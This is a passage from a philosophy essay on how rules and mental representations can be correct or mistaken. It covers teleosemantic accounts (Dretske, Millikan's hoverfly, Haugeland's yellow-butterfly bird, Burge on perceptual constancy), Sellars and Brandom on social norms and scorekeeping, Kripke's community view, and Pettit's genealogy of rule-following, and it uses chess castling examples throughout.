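The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses a crude causal theory that leaves no room for mistakes, because it counts anything that causes a brain state as part of what the state represents. On this theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose that one evening a small fox puts Joan into the state that cats usually put her into. She seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat. But since both animals can cause the state, the theory implies that it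 represents "a cat or a small fox", and so Joan is right.

Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives states either-or contents they should not have. In a version of one of his examples, a cow in the dark makes someone think "horse". If the thought is about whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow in the dark", so it is true. By the same reasoning, the sorter's lamp means "illegal castling or rook under attack", so it has never been wrong.

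One repair is to count only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight. But then we must pick out the good conditions without saying that they are the ones in which people get it right.

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from indication. A state indicates something only if the state, together with certain background conditions, guarantees that the thing is there. Nothing can indicate what is not so, which is why the *Megalosaurus* fossil could not misrepresent the bone. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates how much fuel is in the tank, but it still has that function, so its reading can be wrong.

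### What a mechanism is for

Unlike the fuel gauge, hearts have a function that nobody gave them. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the function. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. Teleosemantic theories use functions of this kind to explain what mental states represent.

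Dretske used ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to illustrate a difficulty in identifying biological functions. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so direct the bacteria down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them up to their deaths. This seems to be a case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still did correctly. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because their ancestors found the sediment by following the field.

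Dretske responded by requiring learning. If an animal can always learn new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signs for its state to be about. Philosophers disagree about whether this works, and the requirement seems to rule out error in any perceptual system an animal is born with.

Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by what its users need. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. It would still mean this even if most splashes were false alarms.

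### The hoverfly

Male hoverflies of many species hover in one spot for much of the day, ready to dart after any female that passes. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land. Females are all about the same size, so a male first sees one at about the same distance each time, roughly 0.7 metres. She cruises at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Instead of turning towards her and tracking her, he turns away and accelerates along a straight line that should meet her path. Given those constants, geometry yields a rule for the turn:

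turn = angle of her image from the centre of his retina − 1/10 of the image's speed in degrees per second ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the result is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he should turn 130° in the direction given by the minus sign.

The fly very probably doesn't represent this rule or calculate with it. An inherited mechanism makes him conform to it, and that mechanism spread because conforming helped his ancestors catch females. Millikan says that the fly therefore has a biological purpose to conform to the rule, which is different from a disposition to conform. A blind male has no such disposition, but conforming is still the norm for males of his species. If a gust of wind turns a male through the right angle, he accords with the rule only by accident.

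Millikan calls this rule "proximal" because it concerns a spot moving across the fly's retina. The male follows it in order to conform to a "distal" rule about things further away: "If you see a female, catch it." He is not very good at this, since he also chases pebbles and distant birds. He conforms much more reliably to the rule of chasing everything that takes up about half a degree on his retina. But only the chases that ended with a female produced descendants, so his purpose is to conform to the distal rule. A low success rate does not change this, just as the purpose of a sperm's tail is to help it reach an ovum even though very few sperm do.

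### Using the hoverfly against the sceptic

Millikan's main target is Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that anything makes Ann mean addition rather than quus. Suppose that no male hoverfly has ever met a female whose image crossed his retina clockwise at 500° to 510° per second. The "quoverfly" rule requires the fly to do nothing at these speeds and to make the usual turn at all others. This rule and the ordinary one both fit every successful chase in history, but Millikan argues that the exception does not help explain why those chases succeeded. Similarly, her red coat keeps her warm because it is lined with fur, and its colour is not part of the explanation.

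If every normal male had a blind spot for images at those speeds, the quoverfly rule would fit what hoverflies are disposed to do better than the hoverfly rule does. But a fly that did nothing at those speeds would still fall short of the hoverfly rule, because doing nothing at those speeds never helped any ancestor to reproduce. This is an advantage over the dispositional account, on which anything a creature is consistently disposed to do counts as correct.

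Millikan admits she assumes that the exception complicates the rule itself, not just our description of it. This assumption depends on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like "grue", so she needs part of Lewis's proposal. But she can explain the blind spot as a shortcoming, whereas we could not conclude from naturalness alone that hoverflies have a standard to fall short of.

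Millikan's account also offers a way to stop the regress of interpretations. If Ann tells herself how to use "+", she must also have the purpose of being guided by those words in a particular way, and she can't put every such purpose into words. Millikan concludes that the most basic purposes are unexpressed and biological.

Nobody inherits a purpose to add, however, so Millikan has to explain how learning can produce new purposes. Rats inherit a rule: if they fall ill within a few hours of eating something, they later refuse anything that tastes the same. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. Likewise, a circus poodle riding a bicycle is using abilities that dogs evolved for getting food.

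Millikan thinks people mean addition by "plus" because they apply very general inherited rules for forming concepts to their ordinary training in arithmetic. The parallel with the fly, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that following the quus rule is not one of our biological purposes, because our predecessors did not survive by following it.

The parallel is incomplete because we can state the hoverfly's rule and explain how it helped, but Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover the human rules. Until someone states them, we can't check that they lead from Ann's schooling to addition and not to quus. Someone may still ask how we know that we mean plus. Millikan replies that if we all meant quus, "plus" would mean quus, and we would express this by saying "we all mean plus". That is true, but it doesn't establish which function the word stands for.

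Averbakh's mistake is harder to explain than a fly's. His ability to learn presumably worked properly, but he learned the wrong castling rule. If learning that rule gave him the purpose of conforming to it, his objection to Purdy's move fulfilled that purpose, just as the rat fulfils its purpose by leaving harmless soap alone. Millikan could say instead that Averbakh meant to play the same game as everyone else, and so played it wrongly. But then his objection was wrong because it conflicted with the rules of that game. Biology may help explain why he wanted to play by those rules, but it doesn't explain what made them the rules of chess.

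The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces "Swampman", an exact duplicate of Davidson. Swampman would talk so much like Davidson that his friends would notice nothing. But standard teleosemantics bases functions on history, and neither natural selection nor learning has shaped Swampman, so the theory implies that he has no beliefs. It also implies that if he said a move was illegal, he would be neither right nor wrong. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman may be mistaken, much as people in 1700 might have wrongly thought that there could be water without H2O. Other philosophers avoid the problem by defining functions without history, for example by what would contribute to an organism's fitness. Although the case will never arise, it shows that on the historical account two beings could be alike in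 everything they do and could do, yet only one would be answerable to any standard.

### A bird that avoids yellow butterflies

Haugeland doubted that selection could account for mistakes even in creatures with the right history. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes his example from a 1998 essay. An insect-eating bird evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and it has a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. In good light, a healthy bird rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland holds that there are no grounds for saying it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. If it eats a rare poisonous orange butterfly, it hasn't mistaken that for a harmless one either. In his view, the bird's response can only mean whatever normally triggers it, which here is the colour yellow.

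Millikan's account seems to give the opposite result. Avoiding yellow butterflies helped the bird's ancestors only when the butterflies were poisonous, so the bird's internal state should mean "poison" and be wrong about the harmless one. But other defenders of teleosemantics would agree with Haugeland, as a dispute about frogs shows. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. According to Millikan, the state that triggers the tongue represents frog food, because catching such things helped frogs only when it fed them. Neander objects that the frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value, and that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet flicked past it is therefore mistaken on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. Frogs with certain kinds of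 brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand, which is a mistake on both accounts.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, make Millikan's answer look strange. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it has this effect. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation might never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, and points out that an animal must somehow be able to represent things as nutritious even though nutritional value is not visible.

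Selection favoured the bird's response to yellow because yellow butterflies were usually poisonous, so a full explanation of why the mechanism exists must mention both colour and poison. When the bird responds in this way to a harmless yellow butterfly, the response fails to serve its purpose, whereas a mere regularity has no purpose to serve. To say that the bird is wrong about poison, we also have to treat the response as being about poison, and the evolutionary history doesn't clearly require this. The bird's behaviour doesn't require it either, since the bird would treat a yellow butterfly in the same way however many harmless ones it has met.

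### Malfunction, misrepresentation and cognitive error

Haugeland concluded that biology has no room for a system that works properly but still misinforms. Toribio thinks this is too strong, and distinguishes three ways for something to go wrong. If arthritis makes someone fall down the steps outside her house, although she sees them perfectly well, her body has malfunctioned. If she falls because an optical illusion made her see ten steps when there are twelve, her eyes and brain may be working just as they should, but she has still misrepresented the steps. Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation", because it involves no reasoning and she is not responsible for it. (The two can occur together, as when a sudden fault in the brain causes double vision.)

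Toribio also considers the bird's rejection of a harmless butterfly to be mindless misrepresentation. The bird behaves as if its surroundings were as they have usually been, and it misses a meal because this time they are not. Selection can explain both misrepresentation and malfunction, because each is a failure at some task. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* goes further and proposes that a very general concept of mistake could unify biology and suggest new experiments.

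Toribio's example of a full "cognitive error" is Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His assertion would be false even if it never affected anything he did. We can also ask for his reasons, and he could see that they don't support what he said. He should have done better, which we would not say of the bird.

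Toribio argues that selection cannot explain errors like Joe's, and supports this with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. After a quarrel, saying "I'm sorry" may restore good relations, and so might a loud explosion that makes the other person forget the quarrel. The apology works because of what the words mean, but the explosion is "right" only in the sense that it works. If teleosemantics defines getting things right as success in some practical task, then every statement can be right only in the sense that the explosion is.

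This may be unfair to Millikan, who explains what a belief represents by the history of a whole system of representations rather than by what that particular belief achieves. The function of Joe's belief-forming mechanisms could be to produce true beliefs, in which case his belief about St. Louis would be a failure even if it never mattered. But this still wouldn't explain why Joe in particular is responsible for the failure.

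Toribio's appeal to blame is less convincing. Toribio cites a criminal case from Sudan, in which a man called Ngok Keir heard noises in a field, thought they came from a marauding monkey and threw his fish spear, killing a woman who was harvesting grain. The court found him not guilty because monkeys often came there and he had not known that she was a person. Toribio compares his mistake to mindless misrepresentation because he was not to blame for it. But Keir had reasons for thinking that the noise came from a monkey, and he would presumably have changed his mind if someone had called out that a woman was working there. In that respect he was much more like the chess player than the bird. Averbakh may have been blameless too, if someone had taught him the wrong rule. All of these people seem to differ from the bird because reasons could change their minds, whether or not we blame them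 for their errors.

### Whether perceptual constancy is enough

Tyler Burge also thinks selection explains the wrong kind of failure, but he would not require anything as demanding as Joe's ability to give reasons. According to the review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge sees a "root mismatch" between misrepresenting something and failing in a biological function. Suppose one yellow butterfly in ten is poisonous, and eating a poisonous one harms a bird as much as fifty meals benefit it. A bird that eats ten yellow butterflies gains nine meals and loses the equivalent of fifty, so it does better to reject them all. If the state that makes the bird reject them means "poison", that state is wrong nine times out of ten, even though it works as selection shaped it to.

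Millikan can accept this, just as she accepts that most sperm never reach an ovum, because on her account what a response represents depends on the occasions when it helped. One of Burge's examples is more difficult for her. An animal's predator alarm might go off too often, and the extra running might make the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms would then be among the occasions when the response helped, so those occasions would no longer single out predators as what the alarm represents.

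For Burge, the mark of representation is constancy, such as the ability to keep seeing a square table as square while walking round it. Frogs again provide an example, which Adams and Maher quote from the philosopher Peter Schulte. Early researchers found cells that respond strongly to small, dark spots moving across a frog's retina, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore such a spot if a large, distant object causes it, but respond to a large spot if the object is small and very close. So the frog responds to the size of the object, not the size of its image. Burge thinks that such a system separates the object from its effects on the eye, and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate about it. The system goes wrong when something unusual produces an image that normally has a different cause. The male hoverfly, by contrast, reacts the same way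 to a nearby female and to a distant bird that makes a similar image, so by Burge's standard his response presumably doesn't represent either.

Burge holds that constancy is certainly sufficient for perception, and conjectures that it is also necessary. Adams and Maher argue that it isn't sufficient. Shivering has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped, but a mammal can shiver when it hasn't. Shivering can therefore go wrong in the same sense as a constancy mechanism, but Burge does not count it as representing anything. The difference is that shivering indicates something inside the body, while the frog's visual system indicates something outside it, and Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter. Burge's reason is that distinguishing a distant object from its effects on the eye is like distinguishing reality from appearance. They reply that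 an image on the retina is just as real as the object that causes it. The fact that the image varies while the object stays the same may not matter either, since a sphere has the same outline from every side and nobody concludes that we can't perceive spheres.

They also point out that healthy visual systems misjudge the sizes of objects in predictable ways, and that a constancy mechanism cannot correct these errors. Adams and Maher compare two norms. Nat says that the window should be shut, and he thinks that he should shut his mouth. The window is only "derivatively" beholden to a norm, because someone has to shut it. Nat is "originally" beholden to one, because he can change his own behaviour when he fails to meet it. Adams and Maher hold that genuine representation requires a system that is originally beholden to a norm of accuracy. Such a system must be able to correct some of its errors,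 but not necessarily all.

This explains why the frog's size mechanism might fall short, but a change in behaviour is a response to failure only if it is already settled what counts as failure. The rat that gives up soap has changed its own behaviour, but it may have done so because it ate poison or just because it felt ill after tasting soap. We need to know what standard applies to the rat before we can call the change a correction.

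Adams and Maher suggest that vervet monkeys may come closer to genuine representation. Vervets have different alarm calls for different kinds of threat, and infants are genetically predisposed to make them. Some evidence suggests that adults punish infants for calling when there is no predator and reward them for correct calls, though other researchers have reservations about it. If so, an infant's call can be wrong in the judgement of other monkeys, who can look for the predator themselves.

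## Standards that come from social practice

If adult vervets do punish infants for false alarms, an infant's call can be wrong by a standard that other monkeys apply to it. Human trainers can usually also say what the standard is. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Wilfrid Sellars explained how such training might give a learner's behaviour its standards, and Brandom later built a much larger theory on this explanation.

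### Behaviour that occurs because it fits a pattern

Learning a language cannot be learning to obey its rules, because a child can obey a rule only if she understands it. A rule for using "red" is itself a sentence about the word "red". To understand that sentence, she would need another language, and to learn that language she would have to understand its rules, so she could never learn a first one.

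Sellars thought it conceded too much to say that children merely conform to the rules, making the right noises at the right times for reasons unrelated to the rules. When a child says "red" of red things after months of coaching, the rules are part of the explanation, whereas a toddler who pushes a bishop along a diagonal may do so by chance.

Sellars therefore proposed a middle category, pattern-governed behaviour, which occurs because it fits a pattern that the creature doesn't intend and may have no idea of. For example, a bee returning from a clover field does a dance whose turns and wiggles direct other bees to the clover. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind, but its movements don't fit together by accident. Dances of this form helped earlier colonies find food, so today's bees inherit a tendency to make each movement because of its place in the whole dance.

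When children learn words, the people training them select which tendencies survive. Parents are pleased when a child calls a tomato "red" and correct her when she calls a lime "red", until the first tendency is strong and the second is gone. The engineers selected the sorter's settings in a similar way, keeping those that gave the right verdicts and changing the rest, so it is not by luck that the lamp lights for illegal moves. But the surviving settings fit both the castling rule and the shortcut, and we cannot tell from the process alone which of these patterns the lamp ought to fit.

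### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Sellars later distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. Only a person who understands a rule of the first kind can obey it. An example of the second kind is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock cannot obey this rule, but its owner can, by winding and repairing the clock.

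Rules about how things ought to be also apply to people. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, gives the example of feeling sorrow for someone who is bereaved, which is correct even though nobody can simply decide to feel it. Sellars thinks the same is true of perceiving and inferring. I can decide to look in the next room, but I can't decide to take there to be a burglar in it. When a child sees a tomato and spontaneously says "this is red", she is responding as English speakers ought to, rather than obeying an instruction.

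The trainers, by contrast, obey instructions. They reason that learners ought to respond in a certain way, and that they themselves ought therefore to do whatever is likely to bring this about. So the rule helps to explain the child's behaviour even though only her parents have it in mind. This also gives one answer to the question about the sorter, which is that its lamp ought to fit the pattern the engineers were trying to produce, regardless of the pattern they actually produced.

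On Sellars's account, three kinds of trained response make up a language. Speakers respond with words to things they perceive, move from sentences to others that follow from them, and act on sentences such as "I will now raise my hand". They also learn what not to say, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", and he thinks these prohibitions matter far more than the positive habits.

In time the child learns to talk about talk. She can then criticise what she and other people say, and so become her own trainer. Paulson, in *Internalizing rules*, calls this a transfer of the burden of instruction from teacher to student. The student runs through instructions in her head as if they came from someone else. She has fully internalised the rule when she no longer needs instruction and the rule has changed how she sees the cases it covers. The chess experts who see at a glance that a king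 is in check have presumably reached this stage.

Sellars's account shows how a rule can shape a learner who doesn't yet understand it, but only because a trainer does, so it doesn't explain how the first trainers came to have standards. It is also unclear what the learner acquires. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the nature of the moves and transitions that are supposed to give words their meaning. If a move is just one utterance that tends to follow another, an animal could make it. If it has to be a correct move, we still need to know what makes it correct.

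### The parrot and the reporter

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom asks how a person who reports that something is red differs from a parrot trained to say "That's red" just as reliably when it sees red things. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees also sorts its surroundings reliably, and so, in a way, does iron that rusts in damp air. Brandom says it is easy to reply that the person is aware of the colour and the parrot is not, but that this is uninformative if "aware" means only that the person understands what she says.

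Brandom, following Sellars, answers that the person's report has a place among reasons. She treats "that's red" as following from "that's scarlet", as implying "that's coloured", and as ruling out "that's green". The parrot does none of this. On this view, nobody can have just one concept, because grasping "red" means knowing how to use its connections with other concepts. Brandom describes the difference between the parrot and the person as one between sentience and sapience.

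Brandom explains even colour words by inference. People normally see that something is red without inferring it, but on his account they can use the report as a premise once they have made it. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, treats such reports as a challenge for any theory that explains words by inference, and returns to Sellars's layered account to help meet it.

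Most of the inferences Brandom has in mind don't depend on logic. Anyone who understands "west" and "east" can infer from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. Brandom denies that she must also believe a hidden premise that if the first claim is true, so is the second. He says that looking for such premises leads to Lewis Carroll's problem. Achilles kept writing down premises because he assumed that an inference could be good only if a further premise made it so. If some inferences are good as they stand, he could have stopped at once.

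Engineers could give the sorter a few connections of this sort. They might wire one lamp for "legal" and another for "illegal" so that the two can't light together, and have lamps for "attack on f1" and "attack on h1" feed into them. Brandom would say that this is still only one response causing another. On his account, speakers must treat some inferences as correct and others as incorrect, and he explains what this involves by describing what they do when they talk to each other.

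### Keeping score

Brandom's two main terms are commitment and entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to it, much as someone who signs a contract is committed to its terms. She is entitled to the claim if she has the right to make it, usually because she has good reasons. Each speaker keeps a running score of what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to.

Suppose Cora and Dev are watching the game in which the black bishop on b7 attacks White's rook on h1. Cora says that White can't castle. Dev counts her as committed to this and to what he thinks follows from it, for example that the arbiter should undo the move if White does castle. He also thinks that she can't then be entitled to say "White may castle".

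Dev asks Cora why White can't castle, and she answers that the bishop attacks the rook. He looks along the diagonal and agrees, so in his score she is entitled to the claim about the bishop. But he knows that an attack on the rook doesn't prevent castling, so in his score she is still committed, but not entitled, to the claim that White can't castle. In Cora's own score, she is entitled to both claims.

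Dev tells Cora that only the king's squares count. That is also a claim, so Cora can ask him to back it up, and he shows her the Laws of Chess. She withdraws her verdict, which removes the commitment from both their scores. If she had accepted the rule but kept her verdict, Dev would have counted her as committed to incompatible claims and would probably have stopped relying on her about chess.

People can also be entitled to claims that are false. If a normally reliable friend had wrongly told Cora that White's king had already moved, Dev might have agreed that she was entitled to say that White couldn't castle, while rejecting the claim himself. His score would then record a difference between what she was entitled to say and what was true.

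Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment is really a normative notion. One problem with the comparison is that we normally assume people are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, yet in the conversation about castling Cora was committed to a claim that she was not entitled to make. The doubt about normativity is more serious. If "Cora is committed to this" only meant that she would probably go on to accept certain other sentences, Dev's score would be a record of regularities in her behaviour, and Brandom set out to improve on accounts based on regularities.

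### Whether sanctions can explain norms

Perhaps Cora is committed to something in the sense that other people will punish her if she doesn't honour it. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they display a leaf from a particular tree. They have never put this rule into words, but they beat anyone who enters without a leaf. They thereby treat entering without one as wrong, so the norm seems to exist in their practice before anyone states it.

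If "wrong" simply means "followed by a beating", however, the members can never beat someone by mistake. Real sanctions are mistaken quite often. After Inarkiev's illegal check at the 2017 World Blitz Championship, an arbiter awarded him the game, but the chief arbiter reversed the decision. Sanctions, like any other behaviour, also fit more than one rule. If nobody has tried to enter the hut with a withered leaf, the beatings so far fit both a rule that requires any leaf and a rule that requires a fresh one.

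One can say instead that going in without a leaf is wrong because it *deserves* a beating. But then there must also be a standard for when a beating is deserved, and if further sanctions set that standard, those sanctions must be deserved too. Brandom accepts this consequence and points out that a sanction need not be a beating. Someone who enters without a leaf might lose the right to attend the weekly festival. One norm is then explained by another, so that there are "norms all the way down".

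Sanctions may well explain how people learn norms and why they keep to them. But a sanction can explain what makes a performance incorrect only if it is already the right response to that performance, so the explanation is circular. The circle isn't vicious if the aim is to describe a practice that already exists. In chess, we explain what check is partly by saying what a player in check may not do, and this circularity does no harm. However, a circular explanation can't show how standards arise from behaviour that had none.

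### Agreement with the community

Kripke's solution to the puzzle about Ann also relies on other people, but he agrees with the sceptic that no fact makes her mean addition. He asks instead when people are justified in *saying* that someone means addition, and how saying so is useful to them.

Ann may say that she means addition by "+" if she feels confident that she can do new sums, though others may correct her. They may say it of her if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if they can see her wrong answers as failed attempts to add. Kripke emphasises that they will stop saying it if she starts answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, whereas we naturally think that she will answer 125 because she means addition.

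The practice is useful because people depend on one another's answers. In Kripke's example, someone who asks a grocer for five apples expects him to count as she does. If people's answers rarely agreed, talk of what they meant would have no point. Kripke takes it as a brute fact that they mostly do agree.

Kripke thinks that if we consider Ann on her own, we can say only that she answers as she is inclined to. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected in 1984 with the example of a castaway who decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of one dash and three dots. When he notices four dots in a row, he is annoyed with himself, rubs one out and checks the neighbouring marks against his model. He seems to be correcting a mistake, although he is alone on the island. Defenders of the community view reply that he might equally have dropped one pattern for another and then changed his mind.

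Blackburn argued in 1984 that if a person's agreement with her neighbours can make her a rule-follower, a castaway's agreement with his own past self should do as well. One answer is that neighbours can argue back, whereas a past self can't. This makes mistakes easier to discover, but it is hard to see why something should be less of a mistake because nobody points it out.

Kripke deliberately avoids saying that the right answer to a sum is whatever nearly everyone would give. That would be the dispositional account applied to the community instead of Ann, and it would face the same objections. Boghossian stresses that people share many errors. If Ann misidentifies a cow in the dark, her neighbours probably will too, so appealing to the community's dispositions would bring back the disjunction problem. Kripke avoids this problem, but he explains only when Ann's neighbours may call her answer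 correct and doesn't say what would make them right.

### A genealogy of rule-following

Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, complains that on Kripke's reading "rule-follower" is merely an honorific we give to people who conform to our habits. To show that people really do follow rules, Pettit imagines "humanoids" who are like us but don't yet follow rules, and argues that practices known to be common among humans would almost inevitably lead them to start. David Lewis had explained conventions in a similar way, by imagining people who keep meeting on the road and have to choose a side.

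The humanoids begin with sensitisation, which many animals share. A pigeon can learn to peck for food at triangular doors, whatever their colour. Pettit says the pigeon can believe of a particular door that it is triangular but cannot think about triangularity, so it cannot try to judge correctly which things are triangular.

Joint action requires the humanoids to think about kinds as well as the animals in front of them, because two who set out to hunt together must each assume that the other has the same kind of animal in mind. Pettit relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who reports that children between one and three already roll balls or build towers with a partner and protest if the partner doesn't play along. The humanoids might invent a word, "tigroo", for an animal they hunt. But if two of them disagree about whether something is a tigroo, they may just give up and go their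 separate ways. Each uses the word whenever an animal strikes him as a tigroo, and as long as nothing else determines what counts as one, neither can be wrong.

Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a learner assume there is one pattern that both can detect. If they disagree, one of them must have missed something, and there should be a reason, such as distance or poor eyesight. The easiest way to find out who is mistaken is to ask other people. Someone in the minority will usually give way, because she wants to be right about the animal rather than to fit in. After enough disagreements, the humanoids learn that darkness, distance and colour-blindness cause mistakes, and can allow for them without asking others. They now try to track something they know they can get wrong, which is what Pettit means by following a rule.

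They can do this without being able to define a tigroo. Pettit compares them to friends who know the way across a mountain park, although none could draw or describe the route. At each landmark the friends are mostly inclined to go the right way, and when one goes wrong, the others correct her.

People who follow a rule don't need to think about it each time. Pettit's example is a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle, singing, and steps in only when one of them strays. He controls where they go even if none ever strays. A chess player has the same kind of control over her snap judgments if she is ready to check them.

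Alexander Miller has suggested that an account like Pettit's is circular, because the humanoids would already have to follow rules to do what Pettit describes. Pettit replies that they needn't reason through these steps. They only have to act as though there were a common pattern and as though disagreement meant that someone had made an error. This answers the objection that the humanoids would need abilities they don't yet have, but Kripke's sceptic will still ask which pattern they have in common, since all the animals they have agreed about so far may fit several patterns.

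Pettit could answer that a tigroo is whatever competent humanoids would call a tigroo if nothing interfered with their judgement. For Pettit, an interfering factor is one that best explains why people disagree, given that they are tracking the same thing. This avoids the circularity of defining interference as whatever leads people to the wrong answer. It also improves on stipulating ideal conditions, because it describes how people discover such factors. The definition works less well when everyone agrees. Pettit has since developed the approach at greater length in a book, which O'Madagain (2026) describes in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse* as a thought experiment about acquiring the ability to converse.

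### Whether everyone can be wrong

If everyone in a town started greeting friends by tugging an ear, that would become the proper greeting there, and it would make no sense to say the whole town was doing it wrong. Haugeland thought social accounts handle such cases well, but can't handle anything more objective. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes the argument from his essay "Truth and Rule-Following". If a claim is about an object, people must be able to make it in a way that meets every social standard and still be wrong about the object. He therefore says an account has "a fatal flaw" if it doesn't allow for everyone to be consistently wrong.

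People invented chess, but they can still all be wrong about a position in it. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight seemed able to hold out indefinitely against a king and two bishops. Experts accepted for more than a century that it was a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson's exhaustive computer analysis showed that the bishops win, if we ignore the rule that lets players claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

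A social account can explain this error. Players had accepted rules for each move, and those rules settled the result long before anyone worked it out. Similarly, if both players and the arbiter forget that White's king has moved and come back, castling is still illegal, even if nobody ever finds out. It is harder to imagine everyone being wrong about the rules themselves. If all players, arbiters and FIDE came to think that a rook may not cross an attacked square, and enforced this for a hundred years, we would say that the rule had changed. But no amount of agreement could have made the sun go round the earth, so Haugeland's objection is strongest where people make claims about things they did not invent.

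Pettit allows that a whole generation can be wrong even about a simple property such as a colour. Violet hardly appears in paintings before the 1860s, and some researchers have suggested that people had only recently evolved to be more sensitive to it. If so, earlier generations missed a colour that was there and that later people saw. But if everyone had always had this limitation, no disagreement would have revealed it, and it is unclear whether Pettit could still count the limitation as interfering with their judgement.

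Brandom replies that the objection treats the community as a single speaker who always has the last word, when it is really made up of people who keep score on each other. In keeping score, Dev distinguishes what Cora takes to be correct from what is correct, and Cora does the same for Dev. Either of them can also draw this distinction for everyone else at once. A lone sceptic in 1900 could have said, "They all think the knight can hold out, but it can't." For Brandom, no perspective is privileged, including the majority's. All speakers distinguish being correct from seeming correct, but they needn't agree on what is correct and what only seems so.

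In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom supports this by comparing the sentence "this swatch is red" with "I may properly claim now that this swatch is red". Someone in a position to assert one can normally assert the other. But they rule out different things, because the swatch could have been red even if there had never been any speakers, whereas nobody could then have properly claimed anything. So my claim about the swatch is not about my judgement, even though I must use my judgement to make it. One can apply a similar test to greetings. "Everyone here will always think this greeting rude, but here it is the polite one" comes close to contradicting itself. Brandom can therefore distinguish cases where a whole community can be wrong from cases where it can't.

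This is a good account of what we mean when we say that everyone is wrong, but it doesn't obviously explain what would make us right. A community of astrologers could keep score scrupulously. They could ask each other for reasons, withdraw claims they can't defend, and each admit that all the others could be wrong about what Saturn's position foretells. They would make Brandom's distinction as well as anyone does, yet their predictions would be worthless. Brandom could reply that this is our verdict on them, and that everyone judges from some perspective. That is true, but Haugeland would still want to know what part Saturn itself plays in making their claims right or wrong.

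Brandom's better reply is that the world is already part of the practice, because speakers respond to what they see and act on what they say. An astrologer who has predicted a flood can look out of the window and say "my field is dry", which conflicts with her prediction. But the conflict shows only that she must give up one of the two claims. If the whole community always gives up the less convenient one, for example by deciding that a flood need not involve water, their scores will remain consistent.

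## Haugeland on standards that objects must meet

In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland said that scientists put their claims at risk, because their laws allow only some of the results they could conceivably get. The claims that survive are credible for that reason. He thought scientists differ in this respect from astrologers who decide that a flood need not involve water, and who thus keep their claims consistent by giving up something they can easily do without.

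In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland tries to explain what such a risk involves. He begins by separating rules that describe what happens from rules that govern it. Toribio illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A detective follows a man round a shop and writes down everything he buys, while the man works from his own shopping list. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has picked up margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the man can't, because he was supposed to buy butter. The sorter's settings are more like the detective's list, since the engineers changed them whenever they failed to match the clerk's labels.

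Haugeland wants to know which governing rules make a claim about a thing true or false. People can't follow every rule by following another rule of the same sort, because that would lead to Wittgenstein's regress, so they must comply with some rules in a more basic way. Haugeland rejects the two obvious candidates for these basic rules, biological functions and social norms. He rejects biological functions because a bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous, is functioning properly even when it avoids a harmless one. He rejects social norms because a whole community can be wrong. He therefore turns to games, and asks what else people need to play one.

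### Four things called constitutive rules

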